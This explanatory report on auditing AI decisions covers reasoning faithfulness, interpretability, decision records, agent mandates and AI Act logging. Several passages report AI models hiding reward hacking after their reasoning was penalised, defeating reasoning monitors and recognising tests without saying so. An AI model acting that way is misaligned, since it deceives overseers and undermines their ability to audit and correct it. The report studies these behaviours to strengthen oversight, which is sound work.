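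People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A bank that stored only the answers would lose 63% of the acknowledgements in the reasoning. Young interprets such gaps as systematic suppression, which may be too strong, since he told the models to select one option and did not ask them for reasons. A bank should keep the reasoning whether or not he is right.

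### What it means when the reasoning leaves a factor out

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant's ethnic origin influenced the model's recommendation. She reads the reasoning and finds no mention of it. If models mention such a factor 70% of the time when it matters, and never when it doesn't, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

It falls only to about 7% at the 35.5% rate for hints about an earlier answer. An explicit mention, however, would give her strong grounds to investigate, so written reasoning is more useful for detecting bad decisions than for ruling them out.

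AI companies value a model's stated reasoning more highly than its faithfulness rates might suggest because it helps them monitor the model. Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it does not exactly match the model's computation. A company that monitors millions of runs benefits from catching even half the problems, but an applicant contesting a single decision needs the reasoning to be accurate in her own case.

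Most models also seem to be bad at disguising their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and university researchers, who told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. The reasoning is therefore harder for a model to manipulate than the answer, and a better source for an auditor.

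That advantage may be shrinking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's newer model can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

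For some tasks, engineers can make the written steps produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues, also cited by Young, had a model translate a question into program code, which a computer then ran. A bank could use this method to work out whether a loan applicant can afford the repayments. The code would be a faithful account of the calculation, though the model might still have copied the applicant's income wrongly. The method does not work for open-ended judgements, such as whether an applicant's explanation for a gap in employment is convincing.

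### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

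Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while solutions with features typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such words.

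If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An inspector who counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

A rule that rewards good-looking rationales could have the same effect on lending. Suppose a regulator approved only models whose reasoning never refers to an applicant's neighbourhood. Developers would have a reason to train those references away, but the neighbourhood could still influence the recommendations. A bank that does no training would apply a milder form of this pressure if it tried five models and kept the one whose rationales caused the fewest complaints. One small run is enough to show that a model's rationales can improve while its conduct gets worse,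 but not how strong the effect would be in lending.

thezvi quotes a Google policy to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A regulator could adopt a similar principle. If inspectors find a reference to the neighbourhood in the reasoning, they should require the bank to show that the neighbourhood no longer affects its recommendations, not just that the reference is gone. They should penalise a rationale when a test of the model contradicts it. The letter to the applicant is a separate document, so the bank can edit it for clarity without changing the reasoning that inspectors need.

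### Readings of internal activity as evidence

The simplest way to read a model's activations is a linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that researchers record and average the activations while a model processes many texts about, for example, cats. This gives them a direction in the space of possible activations, and they can check whether new activations point the same way. More ambitious methods, which tried to map millions of concepts at once, caused excitement in 2023 and disappointment over the next two years. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as lie detection.

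A newer method describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

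Training does not explicitly reward the description for being faithful or easy to interpret, so it could in principle produce wording that the second copy decodes correctly but that misleads a human reader. The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its output.

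The method can also detect a user's gender or occupation when the text only implies it. An auditor might therefore discover that a lending model had inferred an applicant's sex even though the bank had removed it from her file. To show that her sex affected the recommendation, the auditor would still have to change the relevant activations, or the parts of the file that implied her sex, and see whether the recommendation changed.

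Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic already uses translations of internal activity as a basis for monitors on deployed models, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

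Others still hope for a full account. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron-level units in one open model have one main function. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated in some ways. Even if the estimate is right, an auditor could know what each part of a model does without knowing why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant.

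A court should treat a reading of a model's internals as a lead, since the developers who know these tools best do not yet rely on them as their main safeguard. It should be especially wary when the company that made the decision offers a reading in its own defence. An opponent can check the reading only with access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, but for a closed model the opponent depends on the developer for access.

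### Prompt counterfactuals

An examiner can also ignore what the model writes about itself and test what it does. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts counterfactual explanations to language models for this purpose. Its method searches for the parts of a prompt (the text given to the model) that cause the output to have a certain characteristic, such as a negative tone.

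Ordinary counterfactual methods must be adapted for language models. They require a yes-or-no output, but a language model may return a page of text, so Goethals and colleagues add a classifier, a second program that decides whether the text has a given characteristic. Grammar and word order also matter in a prompt, so it is not a list of separate features. The examiner therefore has to choose what to treat as one unit, such as a word, a sentence or a whole document, and how to remove it. Goethals and colleagues mostly replace the unit with underscores, which indicate that some text was there.

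The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the masked sentence affected the decision. The examiner has to compare how often the model gives each answer over many runs. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal in 80 of 100 runs on an applicant's full file, in 30 of 100 with the sentence about her parental leave masked, and in 75 of 100 with the sentence about a missed payment masked instead. Chance could easily account for a difference of 5 runs, but not for one of 50. If the model's written reasoning gave the missed payment as the reason for refusal and left out the leave, the examiner would have good evidence that the reasoning was misleading.

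She could still miss an influence that appears in the file twice. If two sentences mention the applicant's new baby, masking only one may change nothing, because the other reveals the same fact. A file of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times would take 19,000 runs. Goethals and colleagues suggest that trying neighbouring passages together first could save time.

They examine political leaning, toxicity and sentiment in their case studies, not decisions about people, but they presume that explaining the "role of the AI system" under Article 86 of the AI Act would include explaining why the system's output had a characteristic that was undesirable for the person affected. For a bank that uses a language model, a prompt counterfactual would be a sounder basis for that part of the explanation than asking the model for its reasons. The examiner needs the original prompt and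 the same version of the model, and the applicant will rarely have either.

### A new record for courts that review government decisions

In the United States, the problem is most pressing for public agencies, because courts review their decisions based on the agencies' reasons and records. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies have long needed expertise to govern complex matters, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. He thinks AI could help agencies govern and help courts and the public understand their decisions, if the law changes in three ways.

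- **Model and System Dossier:** the official record would include a file on each AI system used in an agency's action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.
- **Material-model-change trigger:** an agency would have to go through a new legal process when an update to the system amounts to amending the rule that it applies.
- **Deference to audit:** courts would defer less to an agency's expertise, and would instead verify that the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

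The proposal's main advantage is that it does not depend on a model's explanations of its own decisions. An accuracy audit measures results, so a polished rationale cannot improve the audit's findings. An examiner can use the list of versions to find which model to use when rerunning a case.

An audit dossier can add to the record of an individual case but cannot replace it. Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise medical files for disability claims, and one summary leaves out a claimant's most serious diagnosis. The dossier might show that 97% of summaries are accurate. To show that hers is among the other 3%, the claimant needs the court to see her file, the summary and the official's reasons, together with any log of what the system did. A court could reasonably defer to the audit on whether the agency may use the system at all, and still review the refusal of her claim without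 deference.

The trigger depends on how the agency measures change. Two versions of a model can have the same average accuracy but disagree about individuals. If they disagree on 6% of claims, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would decide 6,000 of them differently after an update, even though its accuracy stayed the same. Running past claims through both versions and counting the decisions that change would be a better measure than comparing accuracy. The agency should do the same when it rewrites the model's instructions, since a new prompt can alter the decision rule as much as a new model can. An agency that rents its model may not know about an update. Young had this problem with DeepSeek-R1 because he used it through an online service, where the model might have changed since the 2025 test.

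Deferring to an audit assumes that a system behaves the same way in the audit as in daily use. Claude Opus 4.6 has recognised tests without saying so, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its behaviour. Auditors could reduce the risk by examining a random sample of the agency's real decisions as well as test cases.

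Caputo also says that better interpretability methods might one day allow courts to verify the substance of an agency's reasoning as well as its procedures. He calls this speculative, and Anthropic's caution about internal readings supports that view for now.

He criticizes the procedures that agencies have accumulated. A recent revision of the standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Yet the dossier would be another document to prepare and litigate over. He responds that an agency can reuse an evaluation of the system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A $2 million audit adds $2 per decision when spread over a million benefit claims, but $20,000 per decision when spread over 100 mining permits. The proposal therefore suits benefits offices and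 tax authorities much better than agencies that make a few large decisions, each on different facts.

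## Records of what was decided, on whose authority and on what evidence

A person who contests the refusal of a benefit or a loan needs a record of her own case, even if the system is easy to audit. Suppose a bank refused an applicant in March because its scorecard gave her 520 points (500, plus 100 for an income of $50,000, minus 80 for two missed payments) and the threshold was 560. When she complains in September, she earns $60,000, and the bank has cut the penalty for a missed payment to 30 points. A clerk who enters her details now gets 500 + 120 − 60 = 560, which is enough for a loan. The sum is correct, but it uses her September income and the September penalty. Nobody can recover the March income and penalty without a decision record, an entry that the bank stores when it makes the decision.

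AI decisions are harder to reconstruct when the software comes from an outside supplier. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) reports that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds. The supplier may since have replaced the model, and even an unchanged model can behave differently when its inputs and the software around it change.

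If a bank refuses an applicant in March but writes down its reasons in September, after she has complained, it can fit those reasons to her complaint. If she alleges discrimination, for example, it can search her file for a neutral ground that would have supported a refusal and present that as the reason. Reasons that an employee recorded in March may also be incomplete or dishonest, but the employee could not have fitted them to a complaint she had not yet made.

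### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked, gives the following duties:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
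|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log relevant events |
| Article 13(3)(f) | Provider | Where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 21(2) | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request |
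| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 12 defines relevant events by three purposes, which are identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Explaining a decision to the person it affects is not among them. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring or hiring, and the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

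Logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, though other laws can change this. Banks must keep the logs with their records under financial services law. An employer may have no similar rule to follow, so a candidate it rejected in January could find in August that the log of her case has been deleted. The technical documentation would still exist, but it describes the system in general and would not show what happened in her case.

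The postponement to December 2027 and the exemption for older systems also apply to these logging duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that, under the recitals, a change of design is assessed by type and model. A provider may therefore be able to keep selling an unaltered older model that does not keep adequate logs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law is debatable, because the Act requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric identification. The paper's advice on what to record is still sound, since a log can store a score exactly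 without showing whether the loan officer looked at it.

### A decision record for one refusal

For the March refusal, a useful record would contain at least the following:

| Field | Entry | Use to an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 4471, 12 March, 10:42 | Placing the decision before or after a change of rule |
| Inputs and their sources | Income of $50,000, from payslips uploaded on 10 March; two missed payments, from a credit report retrieved on 12 March | Finding errors in the data |
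| Model and settings | Scorecard 4, threshold 560 | Running the case again |
| Output | Score of 520, refusal | Comparing it with the new run |
| Authority | Section 3 of the lending policy, which lets the software refuse scores below 560; approved by the credit committee on 8 January | Checking that someone had empowered the software to refuse |
| Human action | None | Deciding whether the refusal was solely automated under the GDPR |
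| Explanation | A copy of the letter and the method that produced its reasons | Checking the letter against the calculation |

If an officer had taken part, the record would need to include what the screen showed her, what she changed and the reason she gave. A reader could then tell whether she had considered the score before agreeing with it or had simply signed two seconds after opening the file.

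A version number helps only if the bank has kept that version. For a language model, the bank should keep the full prompt, any documents the model retrieved and the output, because a second run may give a different answer.

Goncalves and Correia (2026), in *Engineering Explainable AI Systems for GDPR-Aligned Decision Transparency*, define decision records in much the same way, as links between inputs, model version, explanation and human actions. To save computing time, they suggest storing a minimal entry for every decision and computing fuller explanations only for audits or samples. The minimal entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the inputs and output. The fingerprint can confirm that the data are unchanged, but nobody can rebuild the data from it, so the bank must also keep the inputs if it wants to rerun the case.

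### Records of an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks such as ordering goods or changing files, often for a person who is not watching. It may pass part of the task to another agent. A log that records only the last agent in the chain omits who authorized it to act.

Suppose an office manager asks a planning agent to equip a new employee, and the planning agent tells a purchasing agent to order a laptop.

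| Who | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Order equipment for up to €5,000; pay invoices | 31 December |
| Planning agent | Order equipment for up to €1,500 | Friday |
| Purchasing agent | Order equipment for up to €1,000 | Wednesday |

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's authority as whatever every link in the chain may do, leaving out permissions that have expired:

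K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of permissions of the person at the start, and Kₙ is the last agent's set. The purchasing agent is therefore allowed to order equipment for up to €1,000 until Wednesday, but not to pay invoices. An attacker who took control of the agent would have no more authority than that.

In Tallam's design, one component rules on each action that an agent proposes. Four sets of ordinary controls, over networks, identities, devices and data, then put the ruling into effect. These are the five planes of the title. If the purchasing agent tries to order a laptop for €1,200, the ruling might be to ask the manager. The evidence record has six parts:

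| Part of the record | Entry for the laptop |
|---|---|
| Chain of delegation | Manager, planning agent and purchasing agent, with the limits each received, signed by whoever delegated |
| Decision | Hold the order and ask the manager |
| Policy clauses applied | The manager must approve orders above an agent's limit |
| Whether each control took effect | The network control blocked the order; the identity control issued no payment credentials |
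| Links to related records | The manager's request, the planning agent's record, the manager's answer |
| Cryptographic seal | A signature over everything above |

The fourth part distinguishes an instruction from its execution. In Tallam's example, an agent fetches a quarterly report, and the policy requires the data control to replace personal details with meaningless codes. If the control failed and the record contained only the decision, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent never received those details.

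An auditor can see from the links which records are missing, so she does not mistake a lost record for an action that never happened. She can still use the remaining records to narrow down what the agent could have done. Tallam tested this on a thousand synthetic workflows with some records removed, and the reconstruction never ruled out an action that had taken place. The test covered only the core of the design and did not include live agents in a company.

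The six parts are also not quite enough to repeat a ruling, because Tallam's procedure takes account of what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, it may forbid an agent to send an email because the agent has just read a confidential file. The record has no field for this history, so an examiner would need all the earlier records or an extra field.

The record also does not show why the purchasing agent chose that laptop, because the design governs actions and not the model's reasoning. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer chain of records that runs from the source data through the model's inferences to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

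### How a hash chain reveals alterations

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the record produces a different code. In a hash chain, each code depends on both the new entry and the previous code. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the score in the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Code |
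|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 7 × 0 + 520 = 520 | 520 |
| 2 | 610 | 7 × 520 + 610 = 4,250 | 250 |
| 3 | 545 | 7 × 250 + 545 = 2,295 | 295 |

The second applicant scored 610, above the threshold, but the bank refused him by mistake. An employee later changed his score to 510 to make the refusal look correct. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 7 × 520 + 510 = 4,150, so the code should be 150, but the stored code is 250. If the employee replaces it with 150, the third code no longer matches, because 7 × 150 + 545 = 1,595 gives 595, not 295. Deleting the second entry also leaves a mismatch, because the third code should then be 185.

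The employee can still recalculate every later code, or delete the last entry. Either way, the chain would be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final code, 295, could detect the change. With the toy rule, he could also look for another set of scores that ends in 295. Real hash functions produce codes so long that such a search is hopeless.

Tallam adds a signature to each record and relies on outsiders who hold a later record or a statement of the latest code. This protects well against an intruder. If the bank is the suspect, its signature proves little, because the bank holds the signing key and can sign a new version. The bank should therefore send the latest code to a regulator every day. It could also print the code in each applicant's letter, so that thousands of people could detect a rewrite.

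A hash chain can show whether a record was changed after it was entered, but not whether the record was accurate or the decision lawful. If a bank enters the wrong income for an applicant, the chain preserves the error. If the bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin and records this accurately, the chain makes the unlawful refusal easier to prove in court.

### Matching an action to an instruction

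Companies that sell payment systems for agents speak of verifying intent. What they can verify is that an action matches an instruction that someone signed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, sets out the procedure. If the office manager used a single agent to buy the laptop, it would go roughly as follows:

1. **Limits.** The agent drafts limits for the purchase, such as one laptop for at most €1,000. The manager reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them with a digital signature. These "open mandates" name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them.
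2. **Order.** The agent finds a laptop for €940, and the shop signs the exact order.
3. **Authorisation.** The agent signs two "closed mandates", one for the order and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the shop's order.
4. **Checks.** The shop and the company that supplies the payment credentials check the signatures, the hash and the limits. They must do this with ordinary program code, not a language model. The agent gets signed receipts for the order and the payment.

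In a dispute, an examiner recalculates the hashes and checks that the receipts refer to the same mandates. If the shop had delivered a different model, the signed order would show it. The specification leaves open how long the parties must keep these documents, and it does not yet cover agents that delegate to other agents.

Payment companies have begun to use records of this kind. Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent in March 2026, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. It is compatible with AP2 and links the consumer's identity, her instruction and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record. In November, The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* described a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. Mastercard and Antom also completed a pilot in Singapore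 in which a business set the limits for its agent. These purchases show that such a record can accompany a real payment, but a coffee bought as instructed doesn't test whether the record would settle a dispute. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, still calls the market young and its volumes not yet significant.

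The €940 laptop may meet every limit the manager signed and still not fit the office's docking stations, which she forgot to mention. It would pass the check, because the check compares the purchase only with those limits. The agent might also have preferred one shop for a reason that nobody can see. Finding that reason would require studying the model itself, and the signed mandate would not help.

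An examiner can check a declared purpose the same way. If the bank declares that it retrieves credit reports only to assess loan applications, she can match each retrieval to an application. A retrieval with no matching application breaks the declaration, whatever the employee's motive.

### Tracing stated grounds to their sources

Verifying the evidence for a decision means tracing each stated ground to a source that existed at the time and supports it. Suppose the bank's language model wrote a file note in March giving three grounds for the refusal.

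| Ground in the note | Source in the record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| She missed two payments | Credit report retrieved on 12 March | The stored report shows two missed payments |
| She earns $50,000 a year | Payslips uploaded on 10 March | The payslips show $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year |
| Her employer is cutting jobs | A newspaper article | The bank has no copy, and the newspaper never published such an article |

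The source recorded for the second ground is real but does not support it. Correcting the income raises her March score from 520 to 540, still below the threshold of 560, so this mistake alone did not cause the refusal. If one of the missed payments had also been wrong, correcting both would have raised her score to 580, above the threshold. An examiner can work this out only because the record includes the scorecard and threshold in use that day.

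The third ground has no source. It also cannot have lowered her score, because the scorecard does not include her employer's prospects. Even if the article were genuine, the note would misstate how the score was calculated.

The check on the first ground can confirm that the bank relied on the report it received, but not that the report was right. If the credit agency confused her with someone of the same name, the bank's record will still be in order. She can at least use it to find out which agency to approach and on what date the error was in the file.

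### Stored explanations as compliance evidence

Some proposals also store explanations with measures of their quality. In Goncalves and Correia's framework, XAI-Compliance-by-Design, software would compute SHAP or LIME explanations, check them against thresholds for fidelity and stability, and link them to the decision record in a hash-chained log. If an explanation missed a threshold, a person would review the case or the system would return to an earlier model. Goncalves and Correia report no measurements, only a protocol for future tests, so the framework's cost and its value to auditors are unknown.

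Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, reports a year of data from a real system, a fraud detector at an unnamed financial company that processed 50,000 transactions a day. His central measure is "explainability debt", the share of sampled decisions whose explanation scores below a chosen threshold. The quality of one explanation is

Q = 0.5 × EC + 0.3 × CMC + 0.2 × TS

EC depends on how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features account for. CMC depends on how closely SHAP and LIME agree in ranking the features, and TS on how stable the explanations for similar decisions are from week to week. An explanation with values of 0.9 for EC, 0.4 for CMC and 0.8 for TS scores (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.73. This is below the general threshold of 0.75, so the explanation counts as debt.

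None of the three components tests whether the decision was lawful or whether its inputs were correct, so an explanation of a discriminatory refusal could score close to 1. The second component also treats disagreement between SHAP and LIME as a fault, although both can be right.

Pathak's own table contradicts his main finding, that the company could have predicted a failed audit six months ahead because the debt grew steadily by 0.008 a week and crossed a limit of 0.25 in week 52. In the table, the debt rises from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, an average of about 0.0024 a week, and never reaches 0.25. The weekly samples deliberately included extra transactions above $10,000, so an unweighted score does not measure the share of all decisions that the company could not explain.

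Pathak also maps his measures to the wrong parts of the AI Act, so a company that used his mapping as its compliance file would record the wrong duties. He cites Article 26(5) for logging, but that paragraph covers monitoring, and the duty to keep logs is in Article 26(6). He cites Article 14(5) for the power to override outputs, but it requires two people to verify biometric matches. He writes that Article 13 has been enforceable since August 2026, but the EU had already postponed it. The Act's high-risk list also leaves out software that detects financial fraud, so Article 13 would probably not have covered his system anyway.

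### Evidence that suppliers hold

Jankov and Piernot observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank may use a scoring product from one company, built on a language model from a second and hosted by a third. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, but the model's supplier knows which version of the model was in use when the decision was made, and the hosting company may hold the logs.

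The AI Act deals with only part of this. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The bank is not a party to that agreement, which is meant to help the provider comply with the Act rather than help the bank meet its duty to an applicant. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the hosting company alone controls the logs and they are lost, neither the bank nor its provider has broken these provisions.

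A bank can solve much of this through its contracts. It can require the supplier to state the model version with every answer, give notice before an update and keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring claims. A small bank may have too little bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company. It could instead keep a model on its own servers or choose a simpler one.

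Companies also neglect the logs they do control. In an article on deployers' duties under the Act, the privacy association IAPP says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Full records and privacy

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and bank statements, and perhaps her letters. Thousands of such records are a tempting target for thieves. They also conflict with the GDPR's principle that organisations should keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Records of how each loan officer handled each file can also be used to monitor employees.

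The bank can reduce the conflict by keeping personal data outside the hash chain and storing only a fingerprint of each applicant's file in it. When the time for complaints has passed, the bank deletes the file but leaves the fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. The bank must include a secret random number when it computes the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could guess a simple entry, such as the number of missed payments, by computing the fingerprints of 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. AP2 guards against a similar attack by requiring shops to sign orders with a method that gives a different signature each time.

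Different readers can also see different parts of a record. Verifiable Intent discloses to each party only what that party needs, for instance to investigate fraud or settle a dispute. In the loan case, the applicant could see her own data and the reasons for the decision, an auditor could see the model versions and scores without names, and a court could see the whole file.

Once the inputs are deleted, however, no examiner can run the case again. The fingerprint can still prove that a file existed and that nobody has replaced it. An applicant who discovers years later that the bank discriminated against people like her could therefore prove that the bank had decided her case, but not show how it reached the decision.

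## What auditors and supervisors can learn from explanations

With good records, an auditor can study thousands of decisions at once, including refusals that nobody complained about. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with standards set in advance. At the bank, the auditor may want to know whether the system follows the lending policy, whether it treats groups of applicants unequally, or why one decision went wrong. Explanations and outcome tests each help much more with some of these questions than with others.

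### Whether the system follows its stated rules

Suppose the lending policy forbids the bank to use an applicant's neighbourhood. If the bank uses a published scorecard, the auditor only has to read the list of inputs. If it uses a black-box model, she can change just the neighbourhood in a file and run the model on both versions. When the two decisions differ, *XAudit* calls the files a responsive pair. The paper calculates how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether such pairs exist, with and without explanations.

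Without explanations, an auditor tests random pairs of cases that differ only in neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood changes the decision in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs, or 600 runs of the model, for a 95% chance of finding at least one pair where the decision changes.

An auditor can sometimes learn from a single query whether a simple model uses a particular input. Suppose a bank's model gives 3 points for each $10,000 of income and 4 for each point of a neighbourhood rating, and the bank approves anyone with at least 25. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a rating of 2 gets 12 + 8 = 20, so the bank refuses her. The explanation she receives is the nearest counterfactual, meaning the closest applicant the bank would approve. If $10,000 of income counts as the same distance as one rating point, that applicant has an income of $46,000 and a rating of 2.8, which gives 13.8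 + 11.2 = 25. In a linear model like this one, the nearest counterfactual changes every input that carries weight and no others, so the change in rating shows that the model uses the neighbourhood.

This shortcut works only with the nearest counterfactual. The bank would more naturally tell the applicant that an income of about $57,000 would have been enough. That is also true, and it is easier to act on because only one thing changes, but it completely hides the neighbourhood's effect on the decision. An auditor who relied on such letters could clear a model that breaks the policy.

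For a decision tree, the explanation in *XAudit* is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the forbidden input on the path. If it is not there, she alters one of the other values so that the next run takes a different branch. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree, but on real data she usually finished much sooner:

| Data | Depth of tree | Input under audit | Nodes in tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries at random |
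|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | Gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 9 | Sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor gives the auditor no more information than the decision itself, but with typical anchors the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries on the income data.

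These results all assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, that she can choose the test files, that both sides have agreed on an explanation method, and that the company answers truthfully. A regulator could impose all of these conditions except truthfulness. If the company uses an entirely different model to answer, an auditor who can only ask questions cannot tell. *XAudit* suggests that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer in the company's place.

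A company might also return real decisions with false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already has some of the decisions and would notice if those were wrong. Checking the explanations can then take more runs than they save. The auditor needs about 740 test cases to estimate how often a single anchor's rule holds, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. If the forbidden input changes the decision in 5% of pairs, she has a 95% chance of finding such a pair by testing only 59 at random, which takes 118 runs. *XAudit* concludes that an auditor who thinks a company is likely to lie should ignore its anchors and test at random. Bordt and colleagues, who are much more sceptical about explanations, give similar advice.

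Explanations can make an honest company's audit much cheaper. They can also reveal a fault that the auditor did not think to test for. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. If most test photographs of wolves also contain snow, the classifier will score well, and an auditor who only counts correct answers has no reason to look further. A lending model can have a similar fault, for example if it relies on the payslip format of one large, stable employer.

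### Whether it treats groups unequally

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the bank approves 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is a sign of possible discrimination. Auditors have borrowed the rule for other decisions, but it does not settle whether a lender broke the law.

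Chance is an unlikely cause of this gap. If men and women had the same underlying approval rate, samples of this size would differ by 18 percentage points or more only about 1% of the time. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women were approved, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The ratio can also make a large difference in refusal rates look small. A bank that approves 96% of men and 84% of women passes with a ratio of 0.875, although it refuses women four times as often.

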